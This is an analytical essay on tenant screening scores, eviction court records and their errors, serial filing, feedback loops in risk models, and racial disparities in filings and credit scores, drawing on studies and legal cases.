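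This calculation leaves out the refused applicant's loss. Suppose a refusal leaves a reliable applicant worse off by the equivalent of three months' rent, through fees, extra searching and worse housing. If the landlord had to count that loss too, the basic cutoff would rise from 2/7 to 5/10, so refusal would make sense only for applicants more likely than not to default. The calculation also leaves out the harm that an eviction does to the tenant. Counting that harm would lower the cutoff, partly offsetting the increase.

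### How renters could gain

The argument that renters benefit from screening is that landlords who can't tell risky applicants from safe ones have to recover unpaid rent from all tenants, through higher rents or larger deposits. If they can't recover it, some will sell up or stop building, leaving renters with fewer homes to choose from.

Suppose 100 people rent for a year at $1,000 a month, which doesn't yet include anything to cover defaults. Eighty are safe, with a 5 percent chance of default, and 20 are risky, with a 40 percent chance. Each default costs the landlord $6,000. On average, 12 renters will default, four safe and eight risky, costing $72,000 in total, or $60 per renter per month.

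| What the landlord does | Rent for the 80 safe renters | Rent for the 20 risky renters |
|---|---|---|
| Can't tell them apart | $1,060 | $1,060 |
| Charges each group for its own risk | $1,025 | $1,200 |
| Refuses the risky group | $1,025 | no home here |

The safe renters save $35 a month if the landlord can identify the risky ones, enough for people on tight budgets to notice. Judging by the ledgers, the sums can be larger in poor neighborhoods. Landlords charged tenants without vouchers an average rent of $834, but could have taken in the same amount by charging $719 if every tenant had paid in full. Even with the landlords' existing screening, tenants who pay in full are in effect covering for those who don't.

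But in the second row, the risky renters pay for all of the safe renters' savings (80 × $35 and 20 × $140 are both $2,800). In the third row, the landlord turns away 20 people, 12 of whom would have paid. All 20 still need housing, and if they rent from another landlord on the same terms, that landlord bears the losses the first one avoided.

Renters as a whole gain only if sorting prevents some of the waste. It might steer risky renters toward cheaper homes where they can keep paying the rent, so fewer would default. It might also lead owners to keep renting out homes they would otherwise sell. Both effects are plausible, but neither follows from the fact that a landlord who screens has fewer bad tenants.

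For renters to gain, landlords must also pass the savings on as lower rents. Where builders can add homes easily, competition should push rents down toward costs. In a city with too few homes, rents depend mostly on what people will pay, and the landlord can keep much of the $35. Such cities also have the longest queues and the strictest screening, so renters there may gain least.

### What Abramson's model adds

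*The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies* (Abramson, 2026) models the San Diego rental market, including how rents, construction and tenants' choices affect one another, which an example with fixed groups leaves out. Households in the model may stop paying rent after a job loss or divorce. Landlords see each applicant's age, income, savings, marital status and education when the lease begins, and charge a rent at which they expect to break even on that lease, so the rent includes a premium for that applicant's risk. The cheapest home costs about $795 a month. Households that can't afford the first month's rent become homeless, which in this model includes doubling up with others because of poverty.

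Abramson uses the model to study the right to counsel, a policy that gives tenants a free lawyer in eviction court. Based on a randomized trial in California, Abramson assumes that a lawyer lengthens the average eviction from 38 to 50 days and lowers the share of the debt that evicted tenants must repay from 71.5 to 56.5 percent. The landlord's expected loss from a default at the lowest rent then doubles:

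- without a lawyer: $795 × (38/30) × 0.285 = $287
- with a lawyer: $795 × (50/30) × 0.435 = $576

The landlord needs about $50 more a month to recover the extra $289 from a tenant who will probably stop paying after six months, and about $100 more a month if the tenant will probably stop after three. The average rent at the bottom of the market rises only from $800 to $814, but homelessness rises by 12.5 percent because the riskiest households can no longer afford to rent. The eviction filing rate falls slightly, from 2.05 to 1.94 percent, mainly because those households are no longer renting, so looking only at filings would make the policy seem to have worked.

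This supports the first step in the case for screening, that renters end up paying for defaults. The result depends on the assumption that tenants' trouble lasts, since a longer court process mostly delays the eviction of someone who can't recover. The Midwestern ledgers support that assumption. Tenants in the least reliable of the three groups that Humphries and colleagues estimated paid in about 4 percent of months, and 96 percent were still in that group a month later.

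The model offers much less evidence on whether screening helps renters. Its landlords already know each applicant's risk and price it individually, so safe renters never pay for risky ones, and "screened out" means priced out. Abramson simulates the right to counsel, rental assistance and an eviction moratorium, but not a ban on screening or the arrival of a better score. If anything, the results show who suffers when landlords assess risk well. Single people without a high school diploma lose most from the right to counsel, while married people with more education gain. Landlords who knew less might offer an average rent to some of the households now priced out, but safer tenants would then pay more, and the model can't show whether that trade would be worthwhile. It also assumes that landlords make no excess profit, so any change in their costs reaches renters.

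### What happens to rents when governments limit screening

A more direct test is to look at places that restrict what landlords may check. Shoag and Romem (2025), in *Regulation and Rents*, compared rent changes in metropolitan areas that came under such laws with changes over the same years in areas that didn't. They used advertised rents in 391 areas from the property data firm CoStar and rents that tenants in 307 areas reported to the Census Bureau. They estimate that the restrictions raised rents by 3.4 percent in the CoStar data and 1.5 percent in the Census data, or about $708 and $252 a year.

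Two landlord trade groups, the National Apartment Association and the National Multifamily Housing Council, helped pay for the research and provided access to the CoStar data. The National Apartment Association also compiled the list of screening laws. Shoag and Romem disclose the funding and ran several sensible checks. In one, they used only the years before the pandemic. In another, they compared areas only within states that voted Democratic in 2020. In a third, they let places that eventually passed a law follow their own rent trend, and they found a rent increase of 2.1 percent.

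Even so, the screening estimate is the weakest of the three increases Shoag and Romem report, as they partly acknowledge. They had 35 screening laws to study, only 12 of them from before the pandemic, compared with 166 laws that protect voucher holders and others from refusal over their source of income. All but four of the 35 are state laws, and ten metropolitan areas under one state law are closer to a single test than to ten. They calculate their margins of error as if each area were a separate test, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than they report.

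The details are not very consistent either. In the Census data, the increase is statistically significant only for buildings with two to four homes, and it loses significance when Shoag and Romem use the rent stated in the lease instead of rent plus utilities. CoStar's data overrepresent larger, professionally managed buildings, where the Census figures show no clear effect, yet they show the bigger increase. Shoag and Romem write in their summary that lower-income renters faced larger increases under all three types of law, but for screening laws the differences by income weren't statistically significant.

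The landlord's rule offers a rough check on the size of the effect. With the earlier values, replacing a good tenancy with a bad one costs seven months' rent. Over a 14-month tenancy, a 3.4 percent rent increase brings in about half a month's rent, enough to cover roughly seven extra bad tenancies in every 100. TransUnion's figures imply about that many extra bad tenancies if a landlord who had refused everyone scoring below 600 had to accept every applicant. The 1.5 percent estimate would cover about three, similar to the number expected from giving up a cutoff of 560. If tenancies were longer, each increase would cover more bad tenancies.

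Few of these laws go nearly that far. Shoag and Romem's example is a California statute that stops reporting companies from disclosing most criminal records more than seven years old. It would hardly change a score built on credit and rental history. Landlords might also charge extra for uncertainty or paperwork, so the check doesn't rule out the larger estimate. Still, the smaller one is easier to believe.

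Shoag and Romem's study combines limits on criminal records with limits on eviction records, so it can't isolate the effect of scores. The four local laws it lists are from Philadelphia, Seattle, Toledo and Columbus. It leaves out Minneapolis's law, which would be the most useful for isolating that effect. The Minneapolis Fed's *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening* reports that the city has barred landlords from using credit scores since June 2020.

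Independent evidence on how screening limits affect rents is hard to find. The Minneapolis research tested for discrimination in landlords' replies to inquiries. *The “Scarlet E”* (Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025) studies the sealing of eviction records in Illinois, but it looks at what happens to the tenants.

The closest independent study, by Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), followed New York City's right to counsel for tenants facing eviction as the city extended it from one area to another. Advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years, and by more where evictions had been common. This fits Abramson's prediction that landlords pass on the cost of slower evictions, and makes the general mechanism behind Shoag and Romem's results more credible. But Collinson and colleagues found no evidence that landlords changed how they screened tenants. If landlords could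 easily identify risky applicants, they would probably have tried harder to do so once a mistake became more expensive. Perhaps they were already screening as strictly as they could, or the available records contained little more useful information.

### Does any of this require a score?

The arguments so far support screening in general, not scores in particular. A landlord can also screen by checking pay stubs or calling the previous landlord, and the pooling argument applies equally to those methods. The strict cutoff's gain of half a month's rent in a busy market was relative to accepting every applicant, which few landlords do. If a landlord could already get two thirds of that gain from pay stubs and a phone call, a score would add only about 0.15 of a month's rent.

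Humphries and colleagues had screening reports for a small part of their sample, so their dataset is one of the few that can be used to test whether such information helps. The reports contained credit histories, incomes, and eviction and criminal records. Landlords used them, and across 1,740 applications, a past court judgment for unpaid rent lowered the chance that an applicant would be approved and move in by about 24 percentage points. But among the 332 tenants without vouchers who moved in, the same information didn't reliably predict who would pay.

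The researchers call this result only suggestive, and its margins of error are wide. Tenants whose records made approval 10 percentage points more likely paid about 1.3 percentage points more of their rent in the first six months, give or take 3.5. The landlords had also turned away many of the applicants who looked worst, which would hide some of the reports' value. So the finding doesn't contradict TransUnion's figures, which come from a much larger and more varied group of renters. But it suggests that landlords in poor neighborhoods, where many applicants have similar records, may gain little by tightening their criteria further.

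Much of the risk also develops after the lease begins. Humphries and colleagues estimate that 5 percent of new tenants belong to the least reliable group when they move in. At their estimated monthly rates of change, about a fifth would belong to it six months later if nobody moved out. A good score might identify tenants who are likely to become less reliable, but it can't predict a particular layoff or divorce. In a survey of Milwaukee renters that Abramson uses, job loss accounted for 48 percent of evictions and divorce for 21 percent.

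A score trained on evictions also misses many of the losses landlords care about. In the ledgers, tenants the landlord never took to court owed 38 percent of the unpaid rent.

The best argument for scores in particular is that they can replace cruder rules. A large company that handles thousands of applications will use some fixed rule, and a common one is to refuse anyone with a past eviction. By TransUnion's figures, that rule and a ResidentScore cutoff of 540 refuse about the same number of people. Renters below the cutoff were about four and a half times as likely as average to turn out badly, compared with about three and a half times for renters with a past eviction. The two figures come from different samples and measure different outcomes, so the gap is only approximate, but a landlord who switched from the eviction rule to the score would probably avoid somewhat more losses without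 refusing more people. Renters with an old eviction and good credit since then would also benefit, if the landlord dropped the old rule instead of adding the score to it.

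## What do eviction records measure, and can scores feed on them?

Replacing a flat rule against past evictions with a score changes less than it seems if the score uses the same court records. An eviction filing proves that a landlord asked a court for the home back, usually over unpaid rent. It doesn't prove that the tenant owed the money, lost the case or moved out.

### Filing, judgment and removal

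In some cities, very few eviction filings end with an officer removing the tenant. *Every Month Like Clockwork* (Watson, Garboden and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 187,725 filings in Washington, DC, from 2014 through 2019 and found that only 4.8 percent ended in an executed eviction. *Massachusetts Eviction Data and Housing Court Statistics*, from the landlord association MassLandlords, reports that the "overwhelming majority" of cases in that state also end without one, many of them in a payment plan.

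These figures leave out tenants who moved before an officer came, so they understate how many people lost their homes. The share of filings that end in removal also changes over time. In the period that Watson and colleagues studied, Washington's landlords filed about 31,000 cases a year, more than twice New America's count for 2025, but officers carried out fewer evictions than in 2025. A filing in 2025 was therefore about three times as likely to end in removal, and a model trained on the older records would underestimate how often newer filings do.

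Even a judgment may not mean that the tenant left. In 2024, Lenox Park Apartments in Harris County, Texas, filed an eviction case against the same tenant every month, according to *When eviction becomes business as usual* (2026) by Texas Housers, a housing advocacy group. Four of the 12 cases ended in default judgments and eight in dismissals. Because the filings continued, the tenant must have stayed after at least three of those judgments.

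### Errors in the court record

Porton, Gromis and Desmond (2021), in *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records*, examined more than 3.6 million court records from 12 states and found that, on average, 22 percent were ambiguous about how the case ended or gave a false picture of the tenant's history. A summary by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, *New Research Shows Eviction Record Inaccuracies Can Skew Eviction Rates* (2020), lists four kinds of problem: a missing outcome, an unclear outcome, a duplicate entry, and repeated filings against the same tenant at the same property. Critics of screening sometimes quote the 22 percent more narrowly, as the share of records with an unclear outcome, as Hassard and McElroy (2026) do in *Populist Candidates Need More Tech Policy*.

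The repeated filings are real court cases, but Porton and colleagues count them as false because they can make one tenancy look like several evictions. In South Carolina, 46.6 percent of records had at least one of the four problems, and repeated filings alone made up 43 percent of all records. Correcting for all four lowered the state's eviction rate from 21.3 to 11.5 percent. Connecticut had the lowest share of problem records, at 7.4 percent.

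Four of the 12 states had no unresolved cases, perhaps because their courts delete or withhold them. Two tenants with the same history can therefore have different records because their states' courts keep files differently. This matters for any company that sells one score nationwide.

### Errors that screening companies add

Data brokers often copy a case from the court's website right after the landlord files it, according to Shelterforce's *Tenant screening companies profit from eviction records driving housing insecurity* (2022). At that point the case has no outcome. If a judge later dismisses it, the broker's copy won't show the dismissal unless the broker checks again, and the copy may remain after a court seals the original.

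The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer regulator, and the CFPB accused TransUnion's screening subsidiary of several such failures. According to their complaint, until April 2021 the company often listed developments in a single eviction case as separate events, so one case could look like several. They also alleged that it left out dismissals, reported judgments for the landlord in cases the court had dismissed, and labeled the sum a landlord demanded as the "Judgment Amount". TransUnion and the subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million to settle the charges. The complaint concerned screening reports, not the ResidentScore.

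A correct record can also end up in the wrong person's file. Some companies match on the name alone, and some run "wildcard" searches on part of a name, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights accuracy problems in two reports on tenant background screening reports* (2022). If ten other renters in the area share an applicant's name, and each has a 10 percent chance of having a filing on record, the chance that at least one of them has a filing is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A name-only search would then probably attach someone else's eviction case to an applicant who has none.

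Researchers who work with the same court data link records more carefully. Watson and colleagues linked two filings only when similar names appeared at the same building, and they didn't try to follow tenants to new addresses. A screening company has to link people across addresses, since every applicant is moving from another address. It can check the applicant's previous addresses against the court file, but a name-only search skips that step.

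It's hard to say how often such mismatches happen. The law firm Orrick (2022) notes that about 17,200 of the 26,700 tenant-screening complaints the CFPB received between January 2019 and September 2022 concerned incorrect information. That share isn't an error rate, because people complain when something has gone wrong. But the CFPB points out that even a low error rate can harm a lot of people, because companies run so many background checks.

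### Serial filing

Many landlords file for eviction without intending to remove anyone. The rent is late, the manager files, the tenant pays the rent plus a late fee and the court costs, and the landlord drops the case. A month or two later it happens again.

Leung, Hepburn and Desmond (2020) found in *Serial Eviction Filings* that landlords had filed repeatedly, at the same address, against nearly a third of the households that faced eviction in 2014. Their journal article, *Serial Eviction Filing*, draws on more than 8 million court records from 28 states and links almost half of all filings to this practice. To find out why landlords file repeatedly, the researchers interviewed property managers, lawyers and court officials in Charleston, South Carolina, where serial filing was common, and in Mobile, Alabama, a similar city where it was rare. Managers in Charleston used the courts to collect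 rent and fees, knowing that tenants could usually pay even after a filing. Filing cost more in Mobile, and managers there often kept it as a last resort. The researchers estimate that each filing costs the typical tenant about $180 in fines and fees.

Serial filing was most common where rents were between $1,200 and $2,000 a month, rather than at the very bottom of the market. Timing may be part of the cause. Rent is due once a month, but only about 5 percent of private employers pay monthly, so a tenant who earns enough over the month to cover the rent can still be short when it has to be paid.

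Watson and colleagues grouped Washington's eviction filings into chains of filings against the same household, with no more than six months between them. Two thirds of the chains were single filings, but 64 percent of all filings belonged to longer chains. In 2018, landlords filed 30,523 cases against 17,569 households. Tenants with more than 17 filings in a chain were about half as likely to end up with an executed eviction as tenants with a single filing. A score that raised a tenant's risk with each filing would therefore give its worst ratings to people whose landlords were among the least likely to remove them.

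Eviction filings can far outnumber the households involved. At Forest Oaks, a complex in Bexar County, Texas (which includes San Antonio), Texas Housers found 128 filings in 2024, 88 of them against 19 tenants. If the other 40 filings each involved a different household, the 128 filings came from 59 households.

### How much landlords differ

In Washington, 16 percent of the chains started by landlords with five or fewer homes had more than one filing, compared with 34 percent for landlords with over 1,000 homes. After adjusting for the building, the neighborhood and the tenant's estimated race, Watson and colleagues estimated that a landlord with ten times as many homes still had about 50 percent higher odds of filing repeatedly. They caution that large landlords' tenants may differ in ways they couldn't measure. More than half of the filings in multifamily buildings came from 154 landlords,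 who owned less than 13 percent of the homes.

Evidence from Boston helps separate landlords' influence on eviction filings from tenants'. Gomory's *The Social and Institutional Contexts Underlying Landlords’ Eviction Practices* (2021) reports that large landlords there file at two to three times the rate of small ones, and over smaller debts, and that tenants' characteristics don't explain the gap. Building sales provide the strongest evidence. Ionescu's *How Ownership Structure Impacts Eviction Rates* (2023) reports that filing rates were similar across properties before a sale, then quadrupled in the year a large owner bought the building and stayed higher afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because a new owner may also raise the rent, leaving more tenants unable to pay. Still, a change in tenants' reliability is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase within a year.

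Public housing agencies differ widely too. Leung, Hepburn and colleagues found in *No Safe Harbor* (2023) that, among renters who faced an eviction filing, 46.8 percent of those in public housing faced more than one at the same address, compared with 28.4 percent of other renters. In Washington, by contrast, Watson and colleagues estimate that the odds of a repeat filing were about one-fifth as high for public housing tenants as for tenants in unsubsidized buildings. The Eviction Lab, which published *No Safe Harbor*, attributes most of the variation between agencies to their own policies.

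Texas Housers' *What we found when we compared high evicting properties* (2026) reports average filing rates of about 40 percent at the 30 highest-filing properties in Harris County and 35 percent at the 30 highest in Bexar County. The national average is about nine filings per 100 renting households. Serial filing accounts for some of the difference. About 2,600 of the filings at the 30 Harris County properties involved just over 1,000 households. Counting each household once would cut the total there by roughly a quarter, but the rate would still be far above average.

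American Landmark, which owns about 30,000 apartments, is a recent example of a landlord that files often. Birmingham (2026) reports in *The Eviction Kings Are Being Sued* that it filed against at least 450 residents of Charlotte, North Carolina, in six months, though it has roughly 3,000 apartments in the whole state. Its chief executive, Joseph Lubeck, told Birmingham that the company assumes in its modeling that 45 percent of existing tenants will move out after it takes over a property. Diron Kelly, a former tenant left homeless by an eviction, sued the company in October 2026 over mandatory fees, not the number of filings. Lubeck denies the lawsuit's claims. A screening report that showed only the filing against Kelly would leave out the rent increase of about $400 that he describes.

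### Does a filing still signal missed rent?

Landlords can reply that the records still have some use. Landlords may sue too readily or too often, but they mostly sue tenants who haven't paid rent, and the next landlord would want to know that.

Using ledgers from Midwestern landlords, Humphries and colleagues found that 90 percent of the tenants taken to court owed at least a month's rent at the time. In the three months before the filing, 81 percent had missed rent at least once. These landlords usually waited until a tenant was two months behind, so a filing was good evidence of a serious debt.

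The lack of a filing was much weaker evidence that a tenant had paid. Landlords filed against only about half as many tenants as fell behind, so more than a third of the tenants with no filing had also missed rent. Pattison (2025) similarly found that missed payments were common among renters who lost their jobs, and that the large majority of these missed payments led to no eviction or other forced move.

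This matters for a score. Suppose two tenants each have a 20 percent chance of missing rent in a given year. One rents from landlord A, who files for eviction in 80 percent of such cases, and the other from landlord B, who files in 20 percent.

| | Tenant of landlord A | Tenant of landlord B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing rent in a year | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the landlord then files | 80% | 20% |
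| Chance of a filing | 16% | 4% |
| Chance that a tenant with no filing missed rent | 5% | 17% |

A's tenant is four times as likely as B's to get a record, even though every filing in this example does mean missed rent, as landlords say. B's tenant would have to miss rent with 80 percent probability to have the same 16 percent chance of a record. A clean record is also stronger evidence that the tenant paid if the landlord was A, who would probably have sued over missed rent.

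A screening company could in principle correct for this, because court files name the landlord as well as the tenant. It could treat a filing by a landlord who sues constantly as weaker evidence of serious debt. But it would need to know who owns each building, and large landlords often hold each one through a separate company. Watson and colleagues could trace the real owners only because a 2018 law in Washington requires such companies to disclose them. Most cities have no database of real owners.

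### How one record could lead to another

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Eviction scores could be performative if a record led some landlords to refuse a tenant, and those refusals pushed the tenant toward landlords who file for eviction more often.

Suppose the tenant in the example has to move and is equally likely to rent from A or B. The expected filing rate is 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4, or 10 percent a year. If a record raises the chance of renting from A to 80 percent, the expected rate rises to 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 4, or 13.6 percent, although the tenant pays as before. The increase of 3.6 points is the product of three numbers, so there is no loop if any of them is zero: the chance of missing rent (0.2), the gap between the two landlords' filing habits (0.6), and the increase in the chance of renting from A (0.3). Over seven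 years at these rates, the chance of at least one more filing rises from 52 to 64 percent.

That calculation assumes A has room for everyone. Suppose instead that A owns half the homes, all the homes are full, and one tenant in ten has a record. As tenants with records move into A's buildings, more of the others rent from B. The filing rate is 13.6 percent for tenants with a record and 9.6 percent for the rest, and the average stays at 10 percent. The loop adds no filings overall, but it shifts them onto tenants who already have a record. A vendor that tested its score against the next year's court data would find that tenants with a record face filings about 40 percent more often than the others, and might well conclude that the score works.

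The loop in this example is too weak to explain much of the link between real records and later evictions. In TransUnion's 2016 analysis, prior evictions were about four times as common among evicted residents as among the others. In this example, records would be only about 1.4 times as common among tenants who face a filing as among those who don't. Most of the difference in TransUnion's data probably reflects differences between tenants, such as how steady their incomes are, unless records affect which landlords tenants end up with much more than this example assumes.

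The evidence for the loop's three links is uneven. Researchers have measured the difference between landlords fairly well, as the Boston sales show. There is also good evidence that a record leads to refusals, including the lower approval rates for Midwestern applicants with a past judgment. Gold quotes the founder of a screening company saying in 2006 that 99 percent of its New York customers rejected anyone with a landlord-tenant record, whatever the outcome. That remark is old and came from someone selling the service. But in a National Consumer Law Center survey that Gold also cites, about three quarters of respondents said private landlords rarely or never consider how a case ended.

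The remaining link, that refused tenants end up with landlords who file more often, is mostly an inference. Texas Housers found more than 50 names that appeared in filings at two or more of Harris County's 30 highest-filing properties in the same year, and suggests that these properties are more willing to overlook a past case. The group says it can't be sure that each name belongs to one person, though at least a dozen were unusual enough to make it likely. Even if they all do, 50 tenants are little more than 1 percent of the households those properties took to court. The data also don't show whether other landlords had refused these tenants, or how often tenants without a record move into the same buildings.

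A record could instead push tenants toward landlords who file less often. Large landlords file most often, but they are also the most likely to use formal screening, so a tenant with a record might end up with a small landlord. If a tenant with a record had only a 20 percent chance of renting from A, the expected filing rate would fall to 6.4 percent. That wouldn't necessarily be good for the tenant, because a small landlord's filings are more likely to end in removal. According to Ionescu, a large landlord's filing in Boston had 68 percent lower odds of ending in removal. To settle the question, someone would have to follow tenants with and without records to their next homes and look up how often those landlords file. Record sealing, which Liao and colleagues study in Illinois, offers one possible comparison.

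### Refused applicants leave no data

Missing information can create a second loop. Landlords never learn whether the applicants they refused would have paid their rent (the selective labels problem), so if a score is too harsh on some group, the data that would correct it may never be collected.

For instance, suppose that applicants with a three-year-old filing default 15 percent of the time. That is just below 16 percent, the cutoff in the earlier calculation for a landlord who can find an average tenant within two weeks. If the landlord has records of 20 such tenants, there is about a 35 percent chance that four or more of them defaulted, which would put the group's apparent risk at 20 percent or higher. The landlord would then refuse all such applicants and, with no new leases to learn from, would not discover the mistake. If only one of the 20 had defaulted, the landlord would keep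 accepting such applicants, and the next few dozen leases would probably bring the estimate closer to 15 percent, so an underestimate of risk tends to get corrected while an overestimate can last.

This problem is smaller for a vendor with millions of leases than for one landlord with 20. Chance errors are small in large groups, and some applicants with poor scores still get homes because landlords set different thresholds and override recommendations. The risk is greater for applicants with unusual combinations of facts, and when circumstances change. If landlords keep refusing people who lost their jobs in a recession, a model trained on those people's records may never receive data showing that they later recovered.

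The available data may also be skewed. Tenants with records will tend to rent from landlords willing to take them. If those landlords file for eviction more often than others, a model trained on filings will attribute the difference to the tenants. In the example, it would learn a rate of 13.6 percent for these tenants, whose rate would be 10 percent if they were as likely as anyone else to rent from B.

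Whether missing or skewed data have made commercial scores too harsh is a guess, since vendors don't publish what outsiders would need to check.

### Flagged buildings

The third loop concerns buildings. When a building is flagged as high risk, people watch it more closely, which leads to more filings, and the next model rates the building as even riskier. Mashiat and colleagues feared a version of this loop from caseworkers' visits in St. Louis.

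Caseworker visits prompted by risk scores affect eviction records less directly than police patrols affect arrest records. Officers sent to a flagged neighborhood make arrests there, and those arrests enter the next set of data. A caseworker doesn't file eviction cases, so a visit can raise the count only by changing what the landlord or the tenant does. A successful visit would lower the count. If a caseworker arranges rent assistance and the landlord never files, the next model will rate the building as safer, and the program may stop visiting a place that still needs it.

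The loop is more plausible when the flag goes to the owner. A manager who learns that a building is high risk might stop waiting for late rent and file at once. In the example, a manager who switched from B's habits to A's would raise the filing rate from 4 to 16 percent even though the tenants paid as before, and the warning would seem to have come true. The Boston sales suggest that a change in management can have an effect of about this size. There appears to be no public evidence on whether a risk score prompts such a change. An owner with many buildings could test this by withholding the flag from the managers of a random half of its high-risk buildings and comparing filing rates between the two halves.

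## Do scores fall harder on some groups of renters?

Landlords file eviction cases against Black renters far more often than against other renters, so a score that counts filings starts from very unequal data. The best figures come from *A comprehensive demographic profile of the US evicted population* (Graetz, Gershenson and colleagues, 2023). Between 2007 and 2016, Black Americans made up 18.6 percent of people in rented homes but 51.1 percent of people whose household faced a filing. For White Americans, the shares were 50.5 percent and 26.3 percent.

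### Who faces a filing

Court files give a tenant's name and address but not their race, so most researchers estimate it. In *Racial Discrimination in Eviction Filing*, Lodermeier (2023) applied a common method to Philadelphia's court records that uses a tenant's first name, surname and census block to calculate a probability for each racial group. Lodermeier assigned a tenant to a group only when its probability reached 80 percent. According to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Oregon’s Eviction Filings*, this kind of estimate counts too few tenants as Black, so it understates the racial gap in eviction filings.

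Graetz and colleagues instead used people's own survey answers. They matched 38 million court records, about 65 percent of those they had, to Census Bureau files by name and address. They then looked up each household's answers to a large Census survey from the year before the filing, which gave them a sample of about 214,000 people. Matching fails more often for Black people than for white people, so the true gap may be even wider.

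In an average year, about one in five Black adult renters lived in a household that faced an eviction filing, compared with 4.2 percent of white adult renters. Rates for Hispanic renters were similar to those for white renters, and Asian renters had the lowest rates. The rate was 10.4 percent for adults living with children and 5.0 percent for those without. For Black women living with children, it was 28.4 percent.

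Higher-income renters faced eviction less often, but the gap between Black and white renters remained at every income level. The researchers knew only what a household earned up to a year before the filing, so they could have missed a recent job loss.

The racial gap is smaller for judgments than for filings. Black Americans made up 43.4 percent of people in households with an eviction judgment, and white Americans 32.0 percent. The study estimated that 7.6 million people face filings and 3.9 million face judgments each year. Together, these figures imply that about 44 percent of Black renters who faced a filing also faced a judgment, compared with 62 percent of white renters. A score that treats every filing alike therefore penalizes Black renters more often for cases that never led to an order to leave.

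### Whose name is on the case

Each year, 7.6 million people live in households that face an eviction filing, but only about 3.2 million of them are named in the court records. The rest are children and adults the landlord didn't list. They may lose their home too, but screening companies won't find that filing under their names.

Black women are especially likely to be named in eviction filings. Among Black renters living with children, eviction rates were similar for women (12.1 percent) and men (10.9 percent), but landlords named the women more often. Graetz and colleagues suggest this is because more of the women had signed the lease.

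Pappoe, in *The Scarlet Letter "E"* (2023), argues that rules against renting to anyone with an eviction record fall hardest on Black women. Nikita Smith's landlord filed a case against her in 2012 over unpaid rent. She agreed to a payment plan, paid the full claim and stayed. About two years later she received a housing voucher and applied to Wasatch Hills, an apartment complex. The complex refused anyone who had faced an eviction suit, whatever the reason or outcome, and Smith sued.

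*The impacts of rent burden and eviction on mortality*, which followed renters from the 2000 census, supports Pappoe's argument. Black women made up 7.5 percent of renters with no eviction filing through 2016, 25.6 percent of those with a judgment and 29.6 percent of those with a filing but no judgment. The last group includes people in Smith's position. A landlord could stop refusing them simply by reading how their cases ended.

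Pappoe goes further and argues that landlords have no legitimate interest in such blanket rules. That seems too strong as a claim about prediction, since most of the Midwestern tenants whom landlords took to court did owe rent. But it's hard to defend a rule that treats Smith's repaid debt like an unpaid one.

Mistaken matches may also be more common for Black, Hispanic and Asian renters. Pappoe points out that a small number of surnames covers a larger share of these groups than of the white population, so a name-only search is more likely to find someone else's case. The difference in filing rates makes this worse. In the earlier example of an applicant with ten namesakes, raising each namesake's chance of a filing from 10 to 20 percent raises the chance of a false match from 65 to 89 percent.

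### Gaps in credit scores

Dropping eviction records from a score would not remove the racial gap, because credit scores also differ widely by race. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. In 2020, the average VantageScore 4.0, a credit score some landlords use, was 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people.

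The median score was 604 for Black adults and 743 for white adults. A landlord who refused everyone below 604 would turn away half of the Black adults with a score, while half of the white adults with a score would be at least 139 points above the cutoff. These figures cover all adults, and the gap may be smaller among renters.

Credit scores also vary with family background, so a landlord who relies on them is partly selecting for it. Among people aged 35 to 42, the average score was 630 for those whose parents were in the poorest fifth and 740 for those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

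Researchers and advocates disagree about the cause of the racial gap. The National Consumer Law Center's *Past Imperfect* (2024) emphasizes wealth. The typical Black family has about $44,900 and the typical white family $285,000, so a Black family has less money to draw on when a bill arrives. Bakker and colleagues found that more than a decade of income data explained only 30 percent of the racial gap in repayment, and that adding measures of wealth explained no more of it. They attribute much of the rest to where people grew up and to their families, including whether relatives can lend money in an emergency. Savings may not reflect that kind of help well, so the two explanations are more similar than they seem.

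### When a voucher pays most of the rent

A credit-based score can misjudge applicants with housing vouchers. A voucher holder typically pays 30 percent of household income toward rent and utilities, and a public agency pays the rest directly to the landlord. On a $1,500 apartment, a tenant with a monthly income of $1,500 would pay about $450 and the agency about $1,050. A score that ignores the voucher treats the full rent as depending on the tenant's finances.

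This makes a default look more costly to the landlord than it is. In the earlier calculation, a bad tenancy left the landlord with three and a half months' unpaid rent and a total loss of about four and a half months' rent. If the agency pays 70 percent of the rent, the unpaid rent falls to about one month's worth and the total loss to about two. For a landlord who neither makes nor loses money by refusing an applicant, the highest acceptable risk of default rises from 31 to 49 percent. Inspections and other program costs would lower the 49 percent somewhat.

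The score may also overestimate the chance of default. The tenant's share is a percentage of income, so it should fall after a job loss, once the agency recalculates it. A credit card debt from before the voucher may be a poor guide to whether someone can now pay $450.

Mary Louis had a voucher, a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years and a cosigner with a high credit score, according to The Leadership Conference. SafeRent still gave her too low a score, and she moved to a more expensive apartment. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that the federal Fair Housing Act does not protect voucher status itself, so her lawsuit argued that the score's reliance on credit harmed Black and Hispanic renters.

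The modeling error would matter whatever the race of voucher holders. A developer could correct it by adding the tenant's own share of the rent as an input and testing the score separately on tenants with vouchers.

### How a model without race can still treat groups unequally

A model can score racial groups differently even when race is removed from its data, because other inputs are correlated with race. One such input is length of credit history, which counts toward the ResidentScore. In a 2022 survey by the Financial Health Network, white consumers' oldest account was on average 18 years and 5 months old, while Black consumers' was 13 years and 5 months old, after adjusting for the consumer's age. Black consumers were also less likely to have had help from family or friends in building a longer history. Two applicants of the same age who have never missed a payment can therefore get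 different scores.

Student debt can have a similar effect, because landlords who screen on credit may be refusing people over college loans. In Bakker and colleagues' data, Black adults aged 35 to 42 owed an average of $18,880 in student loans, compared with $10,020 for white adults. TransUnion's *Student Loan Delinquencies Among Renters Double in Early 2025* (2025) reports that the share of rental applicants at least 90 days late on student loans rose from 15 to 32 percent between January and May 2025. TransUnion's head of tenant screening said that some applicants who used to meet landlords' thresholds no longer did.

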